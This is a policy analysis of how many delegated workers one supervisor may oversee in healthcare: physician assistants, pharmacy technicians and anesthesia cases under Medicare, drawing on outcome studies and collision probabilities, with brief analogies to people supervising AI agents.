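No known study separates the effect of the number of PAs per physician from the effects of other rules on PAs. In the 2024 article, Kidd knew of no peer-reviewed study of whether raising or removing the limits improves access to care. He also found no clear evidence that California's limit protected patients. The board's statement to legislators repeats his sentence almost word for word, but he was the board's president, so it is not a second opinion. Kidd is also a PA. His conclusion is still fair, but the lack of evidence applies to both sides, because the legislature doubled the limit to improve access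 when nobody had shown that it would.

Kidd reports that the board received no complaints about physicians who supervised more than four PAs during the nearly three years of the pandemic when there was no limit. The lack of complaints is weak reassurance, because patients seldom know how many PAs a physician supervises and so would not think to complain about it. Kidd does not report how many physicians went above four, and any effect of removing the limit would be hard to separate from the effects of the pandemic or of suspending written agreements.

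Kidd also cites research on malpractice payments suggesting that loosening restrictive laws on PAs does not increase the risk to patients. But that research covers practice laws in general, and states that drop the limit tend to relax other rules too. In KFF's 2021 data, 12 of the 15 states without a limit also let the practice decide on chart co-signature, compared with 24 of the other 36 jurisdictions. A simple comparison of states with and without limits would therefore partly measure the effect of reviewing fewer charts.

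California's new law offers a better test, because it changed the number without changing the physician's other supervision duties. Researchers could compare how waiting times and patient outcomes changed after January 2026 in California and in states whose rules stayed the same. They would also need to know how many physicians took on more than four PAs, because if few did, a finding of no harm would be no more informative than the Massachusetts intensive-care result.

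### Agreements held and work reviewed

Limiting how many PAs a physician supervises does not ensure that the physician reviews their work. Some states require a PA or nurse practitioner to have a collaborating physician but do not require the physician to read charts or hold meetings, according to *NP & PA Collaboration Law*, a guide from Zivian Health, which helps clinics comply with these rules. In such a state with a limit of four, a physician could have four agreements and never open a chart without breaking the law.

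These limits also don't control how many patients each PA sees. Two PAs in a busy urgent-care clinic might treat 80 people a day between them, while four PAs who look after frail patients might see 40. The physician with two PAs is responsible for twice as many cases but has used less of the limit. Workloads would differ far more among AI agents, because one agent might complete three tasks in a day and another three thousand.

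A clinic that reaches its limit can also find another physician to sign. Turitzin notes that a low limit makes physicians' capacity scarce and changes the economics of these arrangements. Some physicians are paid for little more than their signature. A company that reaches its cap on agents could likewise name more employees as supervisors without anyone reading more of the agents' output.

Hawaii's old review rule would have limited how many PAs a physician could supervise even without a cap. If each PA sees 20 patients a day and each record takes three minutes to review, the physician spends an hour a day on each PA's records, so eight PAs would fill an eight-hour day.

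## How many technicians one pharmacist may supervise

In a typical community pharmacy, a technician enters the prescription into the computer, counts the tablets and labels the bottle. The pharmacist then verifies the prescription before the patient gets it, checking that the bottle contains the right drug in the right strength and amount, and that the drug is safe given the patient's allergies and other medicines.

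California's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, limits most technicians to "packaging, manipulative, repetitive, or other nondiscretionary tasks" under the direct supervision and control of a pharmacist, who is responsible for their work. The pharmacist must check every prescription a technician prepares, whereas a physician may never see most of the patients a physician assistant treats. The number of technicians therefore affects how fast the pharmacist must check prescriptions.

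### How long each check can take

Suppose each technician prepares 15 prescriptions an hour and the pharmacist does nothing but check them:

| Technicians | Prescriptions per hour | Time for each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 30 | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 45 | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 4 | 60 | 1 minute |
| 6 | 90 | 40 seconds |
| 12 | 180 | 20 seconds |

Pharmacists also advise patients, give vaccines and phone doctors. If that takes 20 minutes of every hour, a pharmacist with four technicians has 40 seconds for each check. California also lets technicians continue routine tasks while the pharmacist is at lunch, but the pharmacist must review everything they did. In half an hour, three technicians could prepare about 22 prescriptions.

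The table assumes that there is always another prescription to fill. If customers bring in only 20 an hour, a second technician gives the pharmacist more time for each check. With one technician, the pharmacist has to prepare five of the 20 prescriptions. At four minutes each, that leaves 40 minutes for 20 checks, or two minutes per check. With two technicians, the pharmacist can spend the whole hour checking and has three minutes for each. Much of the dispute over ratios is about which situation is more common, and in particular whether pharmacies would use additional technicians to help their pharmacists or to employ fewer pharmacists.

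### California lets the pharmacist in charge decide

Until 2026, a California community pharmacy with one pharmacist on duty could have only one technician doing ordinary dispensing work, though the limit was looser when more pharmacists were working. Assembly Bill 1503, which Governor Newsom signed on October 1, 2025, raised the maximum to three technicians per pharmacist. Each pharmacy must designate a pharmacist-in-charge, who is responsible for its compliance with the law and sets the ratio within that limit. The California Legislature's *AB-1503 Pharmacy* (2025) prohibits anyone else from interfering with that pharmacist's professional judgment in setting the ratio. According to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *The Script* (2026), the pharmacist-in-charge must also arrange enough staff to prevent fatigue and distraction.

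Chain pharmacies had wanted a higher limit for years, and four earlier bills had failed. In March 2024, the state pharmacy board received more than 4,510 responses from pharmacists to a survey about the ratio. The respondents broadly agreed that one technician was too few, and most thought two was appropriate in outpatient pharmacies, according to a background paper for the legislature's review of the California State Board of Pharmacy (2025). An earlier version of the bill allowed four, and the Senate reduced that to three. The final maximum is still higher than most surveyed pharmacists wanted, but a pharmacist-in-charge can choose two.

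That choice may be difficult, because the pharmacist-in-charge usually works for the company that would save money with a higher number. The law also gives some protection to other pharmacists, who may refuse when scheduled to supervise a second technician if the technician's presence would interfere with their own duties. The pharmacist must explain the refusal in writing within 24 hours after the schedule is posted, and the employer may not retaliate. But the provision mentions only a second technician, so it is unclear whether a pharmacist who accepts two may refuse a third.

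Companies can also restrict a pharmacist's judgment without giving an order. Pharmacists told the board's investigators that they would have dispensed a medicine but the pharmacy's software prevented it. Scheduling software could similarly limit a pharmacist-in-charge's staffing choices.

The California State Board of Pharmacy could discipline a pharmacist-in-charge for failures in managing a pharmacy's inventory without proving that they knew of the problem. The board's policy statement cites a 2015 court decision that upheld this strict liability. If the same standard applied to staffing, the pharmacist-in-charge would have a personal reason to be cautious about a high ratio of technicians to pharmacists, because they would bear much of the risk while the company kept the savings.

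California also treats too little help as a danger. A chain pharmacy must always have at least one clerk or technician who works only on pharmacy tasks, unless the pharmacist waives this in writing for particular hours. The rule doesn't apply before 8 a.m. or after 7 p.m., or to pharmacies that average fewer than 75 prescriptions a day. A pharmacy loses the low-volume exemption if its pharmacist is also expected to give vaccines or perform tests.

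The maximum does not include clerical staff, so a pharmacy could hire clerks to free its technicians for counting and labeling, and send more prescriptions to the pharmacist without exceeding the limit. States also differ on whether trainee pharmacists (interns) count. Arkansas allows four support staff per pharmacist and counts interns and technicians together, according to ACHC's *Board of Pharmacy Rules*.

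### Other recent laws and bills

Pharmacy laws often put technicians first, so a "4:1" ratio in a bill means four technicians for one pharmacist. Recent measures have all aimed to allow more technicians or to remove the limit:

| Measure | Technicians per pharmacist | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1503 | Up to 3, previously 1 for a lone pharmacist | In force since January 2026 |
| Oklahoma SB 906 | Up to 4 in retail pharmacies, previously 2 | Became law on May 15, 2025 |
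| Minnesota HF 4966 | No limit, instead of 3 (or 4 if one is certified) | Apparently no progress after introduction, as of June 2026 |
| Mississippi SB 2552 | Up to 5 if open to the public, 12 if closed | Died in committee on February 3, 2026 |

In *Pharmacy Support for SB 906* (2025), the National Association of Chain Drug Stores (NACDS), the industry's lobby group, urged Oklahoma's governor to sign SB 906. NACDS later reported that he had signed it, but the legislative record in Legilist's *SB 906* (2025) shows that it became law without his signature.

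The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4966* (2026) would also forbid the state's pharmacy board from setting its own ratio. Pharmacists would still have to supervise technicians personally and directly and be responsible for all the technicians' work. A pharmacist-in-charge can already ask the board for permission to exceed Minnesota's current limit, and the request is approved automatically if the board doesn't deny it within 90 days.

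Pharmacies closed to the public, such as those that fill prescriptions by mail, have no customers at the counter to interrupt the pharmacist. That may be why the Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill 2552* (2026) would have allowed their pharmacists more than twice as many technicians as pharmacists elsewhere. But if each technician filled 15 prescriptions an hour, a pharmacist with twelve technicians would have only 20 seconds to check each prescription. The bill would also have let a pharmacy exceed either limit if all the additional technicians had national certification. Certified technicians may make fewer mistakes, but the pharmacist would have no more time to find those mistakes.

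A higher limit is easier to defend where machines do part of the checking. In the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Licensing Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), Janjri Desai of Stanford Health Care said that advances in technology allowed a looser ratio, although different settings might need different limits. Stanford uses barcode scanning and has technicians check some of one another's packaging. Doug O'Brien of Kaiser Permanente said technology had halved the reported rate of medication errors in its hospitals. Even when a scanner confirms that a bottle contains the right drug, the pharmacist still has to decide whether the patient should take it.

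### The case for more technicians, and the case against

Broughel and Yatsyshina argue for looser limits in *Pharmacy Technician Ratio Requirements* (2021), written for the Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favors deregulation. They say that a pharmacist without enough help has to do routine work, which distracts from tasks that need a pharmacist's training. Technicians also earn much less than pharmacists, so a strict ratio can make care more expensive. They acknowledge that relying too heavily on technicians could lower quality.

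By one count, the number of states without a ratio rose from 18 in 2016 to 22 in 2020. Washington was one of the four that dropped theirs, and a state commission there called ratios based only on the type of pharmacy "arbitrary". Washington now requires the pharmacy's manager to ensure that the pharmacists on duty can satisfactorily supervise the technicians. California's rule is similar but also sets a maximum. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, whose members regulate the profession, has also recommended ending ratios.

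A California health workers' union, UNAC, opposed AB 1503 because pharmacists were already overworked. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the union warned that having each pharmacist monitor up to four technicians would speed up prescription processing at chain stores but greatly increase the risk of serious errors. The union called the new burden "orders of magnitude greater" than the old one, which overstates an increase from one technician to four. Other opponents feared that chains would replace pharmacists with technicians.

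That fear is reasonable. In the example above, a store that fills 60 prescriptions an hour needs four technicians. With a limit of two technicians per pharmacist, it also needs two pharmacists, who have two minutes for each check. With a limit of four, it can save a salary by employing only one pharmacist, who has one minute for each check. If it keeps both pharmacists and adds technicians to answer phones and deal with insurers, the pharmacists can check more carefully.

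Nobody appears to have published a comparison of dispensing errors in states with and without ratios. California now requires community pharmacies to report medication errors to an outside organization within 14 days of discovering them, which could help researchers study its new limit. But pharmacies don't have to report errors they correct before dispensing, so if reported errors rose, researchers could not tell whether technicians were making more mistakes or pharmacists were catching fewer.

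### What pharmacists miss when they are busy

The most detailed figures on workload come from two large medical centers in Taiwan. *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* (Shao, Chan and colleagues, 2020) compared the number of prescriptions per pharmacist per working day from 2012 to 2018 with how often pharmacists questioned a prescription or suggested a change to the doctor, and how often they dispensed the wrong drug or amount. Pharmacists handled about 52 prescriptions a day. On average, they questioned or suggested changes to 30 in every 10,000 prescriptions and made eight dispensing errors per 10,000. Technicians may not help with dispensing in Taiwan, so the workload included preparing the medicines as well as checking them.

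The table shows how each measure differed with one more prescription per pharmacist per day:

| Measure | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions to doctors | 3.3% fewer | 2.2% fewer |
| Suggestions prompted by a software alert | 4.3% fewer | 1.4% fewer |
| Dispensing errors | 3.3% fewer | 0.9% more |

Busier pharmacists consistently made fewer suggestions, even when software had already alerted them to an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. If the later figures held for an increase of ten prescriptions a day, then for every 10,000 prescriptions, pharmacists would make about six fewer suggestions and less than one additional dispensing error. This is a rough estimate, because average workloads in the study varied by much less than ten prescriptions a day. Still, it suggests that pharmacists under pressure continue to dispense the right drugs but spend less time considering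 whether the patient should take them, so counting dispensing errors would miss most of the decline in care.

The results for dispensing errors are weak. A heavier workload is unlikely to have made pharmacists more accurate before 2016, and the later increase is barely statistically significant. Pharmacists also reported the errors themselves. One hospital recorded 13 errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other only one, although they had the same reporting system and almost the same workload. The difference probably reflects how willing staff were to report errors. Software improvements could also explain the result for suggestions, since the hospitals made them over the same years as workloads fell.

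Two American studies also connect workload with mistakes. *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (Malone, Abarca and colleagues, 2007) combined a survey of community pharmacies in 18 metropolitan areas with insurance claims, and linked workload to the dispensing of drugs that may interact dangerously. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey of Nebraska pharmacists, a third said they had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months. They blamed most of the problems on workloads that made them rush their checks. People may prefer to blame their workload for their mistakes, so the Nebraska survey is weaker evidence than the Taiwanese records.

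### Limiting prescriptions instead of technicians

If the danger is that pharmacists check prescriptions too fast, a legislature could limit the number of prescriptions directly. Japanese law limits each pharmacist to 40 a day, according to Shao and colleagues. Taiwan's hospital accreditation standards for medical centers recommend 40 inpatient or 70 outpatient prescriptions.

North Carolina's pharmacy board, by contrast, could discipline a pharmacist or pharmacy for an error made after the pharmacist had filled more than 150 prescriptions in one shift. A state appeals court upheld this power, as reported in Drug Topics' *North Carolina court upholds pharmacy board power* (2004). In the earlier example, a pharmacist with two technicians would pass 150 after five hours, and one with four technicians after two and a half. But the rule applied only to errors, so a pharmacist who filled 250 prescriptions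 without a known mistake could not be disciplined under it, however hurried the checks were. In 1996 North Carolina also adopted a broader rule against dispensing at a rate that endangers the public, quoted in Carolina Journal's *Court Rules on Pharmacist Hours*. That rule sets no number, so the board would have to show that a particular rate was dangerous.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 4113.7* (Public.Law) bans chain pharmacies from setting quotas for prescriptions filled, services provided or revenue. The ban removes one source of pressure to hurry, but a pharmacist with a long line of customers may still check 60 prescriptions an hour.

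Limiting how many prescriptions a pharmacist verifies addresses the verification problem better than limiting how many technicians the pharmacist supervises. Pharmacy computers already record each prescription, and a pharmacy could not evade the limit by calling its technicians clerks. The limit would still work if machines or AI agents prepared prescriptions much faster than people can. However, a daily limit would not prevent a rushed hour, so the limit would have to cover shorter periods. It would also have to account for difficulty, because a routine refill takes less thought than a new prescription for someone who already takes ten drugs. When a pharmacy reached its limit, some patients would have to wait or go elsewhere, which could be dangerous for someone who needs an antibiotic that evening.

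Counting technicians still makes sense for work the pharmacist has to watch as it happens. When a technician mixes a sterile injection, for example, the pharmacist may not be able to tell from the finished syringe whether it stayed sterile. A pharmacist can watch only so many people at once, even if each prepares only a few syringes an hour.

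## Anesthesia: a limit of four cases joined to tasks the supervisor must do in person

A patient who stops breathing needs help within minutes, so an anesthesiologist who oversees several operations at once can't let problems queue as a busy pharmacist can. A general anesthetic is most demanding during induction, when the patient loses consciousness and often needs a breathing tube, and during emergence, when the patient wakes and has to breathe unaided. Between the two, someone always stays with the patient. In American hospitals that person is often a nurse anesthetist, who is a registered nurse with advanced training in anesthesia, or an anesthesiologist assistant, who may work only under an anesthesiologist.

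Medicare pays anesthesiologists for "medical direction" when they oversee up to four anesthesia cases at once and carry out seven tasks in each. The rule therefore limits both how many cases an anesthesiologist can direct and how much of each case they can delegate.

### The seven tasks

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions for payment*, the anesthesiologist must do the following for every patient:

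1. Examine and evaluate the patient beforehand.
2. Prescribe the anesthesia plan.
3. Take part personally in the most demanding parts of the plan, including induction and emergence if the patient has them.
4. Ensure that a qualified person performs every other part.
5. Monitor the anesthetic at frequent intervals.
6. Remain physically present and available to treat emergencies immediately.
7. Provide any care the patient needs afterwards.

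The anesthesiologist must also record in the patient's chart that they did the first and last tasks and were present for the most demanding parts. The record's reliability depends on the anesthesiologist who writes it, and some supervisors have billed for work they did not attend.

Under Medicare's billing manual, as revised by CMS's *Payment for Moderate Sedation Services* (2017), every overlapping case counts toward the four, including those of patients who don't have Medicare. Partners in a group practice may divide the work, so that one examines the patient beforehand and another directs the anesthetic, if the chart names them. An anesthesiologist who is directing cases may also give an epidural to a woman in labor, check patients in the recovery room or deal with a short emergency nearby. The manual doesn't define "frequent intervals". An anesthesiologist who directs a student nurse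 anesthetist may have only two cases.

The required tasks can restrict an anesthesiologist more than the four-case limit does. Suppose they take 20 minutes per patient. If four rooms each run four-hour operations, one patient an hour passes through on average, and the tasks fill a third of the anesthesiologist's time. If the same rooms run 30-minute procedures, eight patients an hour pass through, and the tasks would take 160 minutes of every hour, so the anesthesiologist could cover only one room. A limit on the number of physician assistants or pharmacy technicians doesn't adjust to the work this way.

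### What a fifth case costs

Medicare prices an anesthetic in units. Each procedure has a set number of base units, and every 15 minutes adds one time unit. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, a guide from a company that processes Medicare claims, gives the example of a procedure in Alaska with 13 base units that lasted 321 minutes. At the 2018 rate of $30.89 a unit, the full fee was $1,062.62. When an anesthesiologist directs a nurse anesthetist on the case, each gets half.

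With more than four cases at once, the work becomes "medical supervision", and the anesthesiologist gets only three base units per case, however long it lasts. The table applies these rules to identical Medicare cases that run at the same time:

| Cases at once | Anesthesiologist's fee per case | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, performed alone | $1,062.62 | $1,062.62 |
| 2, directed | $531.31 | $1,062.62 |
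| 3, directed | $531.31 | $1,593.93 |
| 4, directed | $531.31 | $2,125.24 |
| 5, supervised | $92.67 | $463.35 |

The fifth case reduces the anesthesiologist's total by 78%. Anesthesiologists who prove they were present at each induction get one more unit per case, bringing the total for five to $617.80. According to AAPC's *Back to basics learn how anesthesia service categories impact billing*, an article for medical billing staff, a fifth case changes the category even if it overlaps for only a minute.

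Missing a task can be just as expensive. Noridian treats a case as medical supervision if the anesthesiologist did not perform all seven tasks. The CMS manual is stricter about absence, allowing no fee under the usual schedule if the anesthesiologist leaves the operating area for more than a short time or is otherwise unable to respond.

Medicare pays a physician more for directing more cases, up to the limit of four, but it has reduced this incentive. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional rules for payment of anesthesia services*, Medicare paid 60% of the full fee for each directed case in 1994, so directing two cases earned 20% more than performing one alone. It lowered the share in steps to 50% by 1998. Directing two cases now earns the same as performing one, and directing four earns twice as much.

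### A condition of payment

Medical direction does not legally prohibit a fifth case. A hospital may use nurse anesthetists without medical direction, and Medicare then pays the nurse anesthetists the full fee. The American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology, which represents them, calls medical direction "a payment rule, not a quality standard" in *"Physician Supervision" and "Medical Direction" Made Simple* and traces the rule to a 1982 effort to stop anesthesiologists from billing fraudulently.

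A separate Medicare rule for hospitals requires the surgeon or other operating practitioner, or an immediately available anesthesiologist, to supervise each nurse anesthetist. It sets no limit on how many nurse anesthetists one person may supervise, and a governor can opt their state out of it. In July 2026 Vermont became the 26th state to opt out, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont opts out of physician supervision of CRNAs* (2026).

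A payment condition has a practical advantage over a ban because a supervisor who claims the fee must state how many cases overlapped. But it does not bind a hospital that doesn't want the fee. A government that buys work done by AI agents could set similar conditions, but they would not affect a company that uses agents only for itself.

### The chance that two cases need the supervisor at once

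An anesthesiologist who has plenty of time on average for four cases still cannot attend two inductions at the same time. Simple probability gives the expected frequency of these overlaps.

Suppose there are *n* cases, each needs the supervisor in person for a share *p* of the time, and the needs of one case have nothing to do with those of another. At any given moment, the chance that no case needs the supervisor is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that exactly one does is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). In every other situation at least two cases need the supervisor, so the chance of a collision is:

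1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

If four cases each need the supervisor 10% of the time, the chance that none does at a given moment is 0.656, and the chance that exactly one does is 0.292. The chance that two or more do is therefore 0.052, or about 5%.

| Cases | Collisions if each case needs the supervisor 10% of the time | Collisions if each needs the supervisor 50% of the time |
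|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% | 50% |
| 4 | 5% | 69% |
| 8 | 19% | 96% |

In an eight-hour day, 5% is about 25 minutes and 19% is about 90. Doubling the cases from four to eight more than triples the collisions because any two cases can collide, and the number of possible pairs rises from 6 to 28.

The 50% column better matches the start of the day, when all the rooms are due to begin at the same time and most patients need the anesthesiologist within the same half hour. A supervisor whose cases take up 40% of the day on average may be badly overstretched at 7:30 and have little to do at 10. The same could happen to someone who starts 20 AI agents together, or whose agents all stop when a shared service fails.

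Sharing cases helps most when each case needs attention only occasionally. If two anesthesiologists cover four cases each without helping each other, and each case needs attention 10% of the time, at least one of them is needed in two or more rooms at once 10% of the time. If they cover all eight rooms together, a patient has to wait only when three or more need attention at once, which happens 4% of the time. When each case needs attention 50% of the time, sharing lowers the figure only from 90% to 86%, because neither colleague is likely to be free.

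### Collisions in a real hospital

In *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, Epstein and Dexter (2012) looked for these collisions in a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They identified the critical portions of each case, when the supervisor must be present. They counted induction from the patient's arrival in the room until three minutes after the breathing tube was in, and emergence for three minutes from the tube's removal. They also included tasks such as turning a patient face down, and prolonged danger signs such as a blood oxygen level below 90% for two minutes.

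The researchers then calculated how many anesthesiologists the hospital would have needed, minute by minute. They counted a supervision lapse when, for at least five minutes, more critical portions occurred at once than there were anesthesiologists free to attend. They assumed that any free anesthesiologist could help in any room. With six rooms and two anesthesiologists, for example, one could start anesthesia for a colleague's third patient while the colleague started it for the second. If a patient in another room then developed breathing trouble while one in a fourth room needed to wake up, both anesthesiologists would be busy, and the next induction would have to wait.

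The table shows the share of days that would have had at least one lapse:

| Rooms per anesthesiologist | Whole day | After 8 a.m., if other staff cover breaks | After 8 a.m., if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 14% | 62% |

The lapses occurred almost entirely at the start of the day. On at least 96% of days, the number of critical portions peaked by 8 a.m. Epstein and Dexter did not test four rooms per anesthesiologist, the limit Medicare allows, but lapses would have been at least as common, since the hospital would have had six anesthesiologists instead of eight for its 24 rooms.

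Increasing the number of anesthesiologists from 12, or one for every two rooms, to about 14 reduced the share of days with lapses from 35% to 12%. In an earlier French simulation by Paoletti and Marty, having one unassigned anesthesiologist who could go wherever needed also greatly reduced the risk. Lapses were more common in hospitals with shorter operations, because inductions and emergences are more frequent there.

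Epstein and Dexter suggested that a hospital could either stagger its first operations so that each anesthesiologist's patients are ready at different times, or bring in additional anesthesiologists for the first hour and release them to other duties afterwards. Their figure of 14% for three rooms represents either remedy, but it is probably too low for staggered starts, because the calculation leaves out the critical portions before 8 a.m. Staggering would move some of those portions to later in the morning, when they could coincide with other demands on the anesthesiologist.

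Either remedy costs money. The later starts leave some surgeons waiting, and a hospital with three rooms per anesthesiologist also needs more staff to cover lunch. Epstein and Dexter concluded that this would offset the savings from having fewer anesthesiologists.

### "Overlaps", not lapses

The study angered the anesthesiologists' professional society. In a letter to the journal, Abouleish and Stead, who served on one of the society's committees, argued that the researchers had found only "overlaps" and had not shown any failure of care. The records did not show what the anesthesiologists did. If two patients were ready at once, the second operation may have started late. They also objected to the term "supervision", which in Medicare billing means the lower category with fewer duties.

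Four officers of the society made similar points in a second letter. They wanted the researchers to stop using "lapse" both for a delayed induction, which loses the surgeon some time, and for a collapse in blood pressure when no anesthesiologist is free, from which the patient may die. They also said that the definition of critical portions was far too broad and that anesthesiologists already stagger their starts informally.

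These objections are largely right. The 35% is the share of days with at least one shortage, not of patients left without a supervisor. Physical danger signs accounted for only about 15% of critical minutes, so most of the overlaps involved events that staff could postpone. The officers' claim that the anesthesiologist in the study stayed with each patient until the surgical team took over is weaker, because the study defined induction as ending three minutes after the breathing tube was in.

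The delay is still a drawback of the rule. The hospital's first patients took an average of 22 minutes from entering the operating room to being ready for the surgical team. Epstein and Dexter used that as the expected wait for a second patient when nobody else could help. By the same reasoning, the last of four patients who were ready together would wait more than an hour. A hospital that starts four rooms on time with one anesthesiologist and no help is therefore probably not meeting the conditions for medical direction.

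Whether a collision causes delay or endangers safety depends on whether the work can stop. An AI agent that pauses until someone approves its next step resembles a patient waiting for induction. An agent that keeps sending payments while its supervisor is busy is more like the patient with falling blood pressure, and the cap for such agents would need to be much lower.

### Complications within the limit

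Medicare has used the limit of four since at least the 1990s, but a large study of how patients fared at different numbers below it came only in 2022. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues) compared 578,815 adults who had major surgery, other than heart surgery, in 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The study used the times anesthesiologists signed in and out of each case to calculate how many operations each one was covering on average. An anesthesiologist who covered two rooms for the first half of an operation and four for the second half would average three.

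The researchers matched patients across the groups by health, operation and hospital. They then counted how many died within 30 days or had a major complication, such as serious bleeding, infection or heart trouble.

| Average number of overlapping operations | Death or major complication | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% | Comparison group |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
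| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

Compared with patients whose anesthesiologist covered up to two operations, about two more per 1,000 died or had a complication when the anesthesiologist covered two to three, and about seven more when the anesthesiologist covered three to four. All of these anesthesiologists were within Medicare's limit of four. If the additional operations caused the difference, risk starts to rise below that limit. It rose more between the second and third groups than between the first and second, but three groups are too few to show where a threshold might be.

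This is better evidence about supervision than anything available on physician assistants or pharmacy technicians, because it compares outcomes for the same kind of supervisor with different numbers of delegated cases. But it is observational, so confounding could distort the result in either direction. The hospital may be short of nurses or recovery beds on days when anesthesiologists have four rooms, which would make covering four rooms look more harmful than it is. Schedulers may also give fewer rooms to an anesthesiologist with a difficult patient, which would make covering four rooms look safer than it is.

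Sign-in times also show who was responsible for a patient but not who was in the room, so the study doesn't show whether patients did worse because the anesthesiologist arrived late for induction, checked on them less often or was slow to reach an emergency. Because the study combines deaths with complications, it is unclear how many of the additional seven per 1,000 died. Kheterpal, the senior author, said other researchers needed to replicate the result, according to the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*.

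A later study found no such harm, but it hardly tests the same question. *The impact of an anesthesia residency teaching service on anesthesia-controlled time* (Lynch, Mongan and Hoefnagel, 2024) compared 15,084 operations at one Florida hospital system in 2020 and 2021. Anesthesiologists worked alone in 939 of them, supervised trainee doctors in 2,644 and supervised nurse anesthetists or assistants in 11,501. There were no clinically meaningful differences among the three groups in deaths or in heart, lung and kidney complications.

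No anesthesiologist in that study had more than three rooms, and the researchers did not separate two rooms from three. A difference of two patients per 1,000, like the one Burns and colleagues found between those levels, would amount to about two people among the 939 whose anesthesiologist worked alone. The anesthesiologists who worked alone also had healthier patients, mostly at a community hospital. Still, anesthesiologists were present for induction, and for emergence where necessary, in every supervised case, so the results fit the idea that two or three rooms are manageable if the supervisor attends the hardest parts.

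### Nurse anesthetists who want no supervisor

Nurse anesthetists' representatives think the number is irrelevant because their members don't need supervision. In a letter to the US health secretary, AANA (2025) asked the government to end the federal hospital supervision rule. The association says that no evidence supports the rule, and that 44 states have no requirement in their nursing or medical laws for a physician to supervise nurse anesthetists. The rule was evidently still in force a year later, when Vermont opted out of it.

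The letter relies on three pieces of research. A 2010 study found no difference in outcomes between states that had opted out and those that had not. A 2016 study found similar complication rates whether a nurse anesthetist worked alone, an anesthesiologist worked alone or the two worked as a team. A 2014 review by Cochrane, a research network that assesses medical evidence, reached no conclusion on whether any of these arrangements was safer.

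The Cochrane review is weaker support than AANA suggests, because being unable to rank the arrangements doesn't show that they are equally safe. The comparison of states is also limited, because opting out lets hospitals stop supervising nurse anesthetists but doesn't require them to. Many patients in opt-out states may still have had an anesthesiologist overseeing their care.

AANA also cites Epstein and Dexter's 35% as proof that anesthesiologists are "consistently failing" to meet Medicare's requirements while collecting half the fee. The study did not examine whether anyone billed for a task they had missed. AANA's leaflet *Inflexible staffing structure potential reduced revenue* even labels a team with three assistants per anesthesiologist "failed medical direction" and warns of fraud, although Medicare allows four. With 12 assistants, the leaflet puts salaries at $4.76 million with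 four anesthesiologists and $5.64 million with six, so closer supervision costs about 18% more.

The other side also has an interest in the outcome. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Be the Solution HCE White Paper 2022* (2022) describes the hospital supervision rule as a "patient safety standard". It reports that medically related cancellations of surgery fell by 88% when an anesthesiologist was involved. That is a reason to have an anesthesiologist prepare patients for surgery, but it is little evidence of how many operating rooms one anesthesiologist should supervise.

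If supervision made no difference, patients at the 23 hospitals should have done equally well however many rooms the anesthesiologist was covering, so the results are evidence that it matters there. But those hospitals had organized their care around an anesthesiologist who would come when called. A nurse anesthetist who expects that help may be worse off when it arrives late than one who has always worked without it. The results therefore suggest that having a supervisor cover more cases at once is risky where staff depend on the supervisor. They do not show how patients would fare with experienced nurse anesthetists working on their own.

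## How near the supervisor must be: Medicare's general, direct and personal supervision

Medicare pays for medical direction only if the anesthesiologist directs no more than four cases and is physically present. For most other work that physicians delegate, it sets no numerical limit and regulates only how near the supervisor must be. This used to limit how much work a physician could supervise, because one who had to be in one office could not supervise in another at the same time. Since 2020, Medicare has often let supervisors be "present" by live video, and in January 2026 it made this permanent for most services. The change removed much of the indirect limit on how much one physician can supervise.

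### The three levels

Medicare's definitions of general, direct and personal supervision are in *§ 410.32 Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Under general supervision, the physician directs and controls the procedure overall but does not have to be present. For example, a technologist can X-ray an injured wrist at a patient's home with a portable machine while the physician is miles away. The physician is still responsible for training the staff who perform the procedure and for maintaining the equipment.

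Direct supervision traditionally required the physician to be in the office suite, though not necessarily in the room, and "immediately available" to help throughout the procedure. It applies, for instance, when a nurse injects a drug in a doctor's office, so that the nurse can call the physician in if the patient reacts badly.

Personal supervision means that the physician is in the room during the procedure. The regulation names no test that requires it. Inducing anesthesia is a familiar example of work that the supervisor must attend, though it comes under Medicare's separate anesthesia rule.

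Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians may also supervise tests where state law allows. The levels apply only to performing the test, and a physician must still interpret the result (Radiology Today, 2015). If supervision is below the required level, Medicare treats the test as not "reasonable and necessary" and does not pay for it.

### How a service gets its level

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets a supervision level for each test in the physician fee schedule, its list of services and payment rates. General supervision is the default, but riskier or more complex tests can require closer supervision. CMS has described the levels as minimums for payment, so a physician may need to stay closer to a frail patient than the schedule requires.

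CMS can also change the supervision level for a service when the service itself hasn't changed. It lowered the requirement from direct to general supervision for blood transfusions, nail trimming and drawing blood from an artery in hospital outpatient departments, according to Bradley's *CMS Lowers Physician Supervision Requirement for Outpatient Therapeutic Services* (2019). When it lowered the requirement for outpatient treatment more broadly in 2020, it said it expected hospitals' own policies to require closer supervision of complex treatments.

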